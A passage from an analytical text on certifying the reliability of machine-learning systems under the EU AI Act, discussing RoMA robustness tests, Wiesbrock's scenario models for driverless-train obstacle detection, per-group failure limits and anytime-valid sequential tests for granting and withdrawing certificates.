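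The certificate also does not cover deliberate attacks. RoMA draws its disturbances at random, and Levy and Perl say that it measures only accidental failures. This limit is reasonable for a reliability test, but Article 15 also requires resilience against people who craft inputs to make a system fail, so the certificate covers only part of that article.

### Describing the conditions of use

In RoMA, ε is only the size of the disturbance around a given photograph, although Levy and Perl describe it as the domain in which the system will operate. The authority must also specify which photographs to start from and how often each kind should occur. Wiesbrock shows how much work this takes for a system that detects obstacles in front of driverless trains.

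The first step is to list everything that can appear in a scene and its properties. Wiesbrock describes a railway line as a series of sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. Signals have a type, a state and a position relative to the track, and the weather has wind, rain and temperature. Dividing each property into a few classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind, sorts all possible scenes into a finite number of combinations.

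Each combination then needs a probability. Ten properties with four classes each produce about a million combinations, too many to fill in by hand. Wiesbrock's method requires only knowing how often each class occurs on its own and how the properties influence one another, such as there being fewer pedestrians on rainy days. Software calculates the remaining probabilities and draws test scenes from them. The same model can supply the weights for correcting existing test results.

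The modeller also has to decide when to stop dividing. Wiesbrock proposes continuing until all scenes in a combination are about equally likely to cause a failure. He concedes that this is hardly achievable in practice, but argues that a rough model is better than none. That argument is reasonable for a claim of 90% accuracy, but not for a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁹.

A system can also have an acceptable average failure rate and still serve one group badly. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train is allowed to miss a person on the track at most once in 10⁸ encounters. It misses light-skinned people once in 10¹⁰ encounters and dark-skinned people twice in 10⁸. If the groups are equally large, the average is almost exactly at the limit, although the system misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Wiesbrock concludes that the limit must hold for each group separately. At this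 limit, each group then needs about 300 million tests of its own without a failure.

### Certificates that need checking again

Under Article 9, risk management is a continuous process that uses data gathered after a product goes on sale. Levy and Perl likewise want a new test after every material change, and write that repeating a test "either confirms or defeats the original certificate". An ordinary statistical test can't be that decisive, because a system whose failure probability is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time. A developer who can keep resubmitting that system has about an even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

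Anytime-valid tests avoid this problem because their error rate holds however often someone checks the results. The confidence sequences that Ray and Thakkar use have the same property. One such test works like a betting account that starts with a balance of 1. For a failure-rate limit of 10⁻⁴, each success multiplies the balance by about 1.00005 and each failure halves it. If the true failure rate is at or above the limit, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the balance does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in twenty, even if testing continues forever. The authority can therefore issue a certificate as soon as the balance reaches 20.

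This takes about 60,000 trials without a failure, twice as many as a fixed-length test. In return, the developer can continue after a failure by adding about 13,900 successful trials to the total, with no correction for having checked the results partway through.

After the product goes on sale, a second account can run in the opposite direction. It doubles with each failure and is multiplied by about 0.9999 with each success. The authority withdraws the certificate if the balance reaches 20. A system that stays within the limit has at most a 5% chance of ever losing its certificate this way, while one that fails at ten times the limit would typically lose it after about 5,000 uses. The method depends on someone noticing and reporting the failures.

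Both accounts must restart when the developer changes the system. A product with 5,000 recorded uses a week would need 12 weeks without a failure to earn a certificate, so a developer who retrains the network every month could never earn one.
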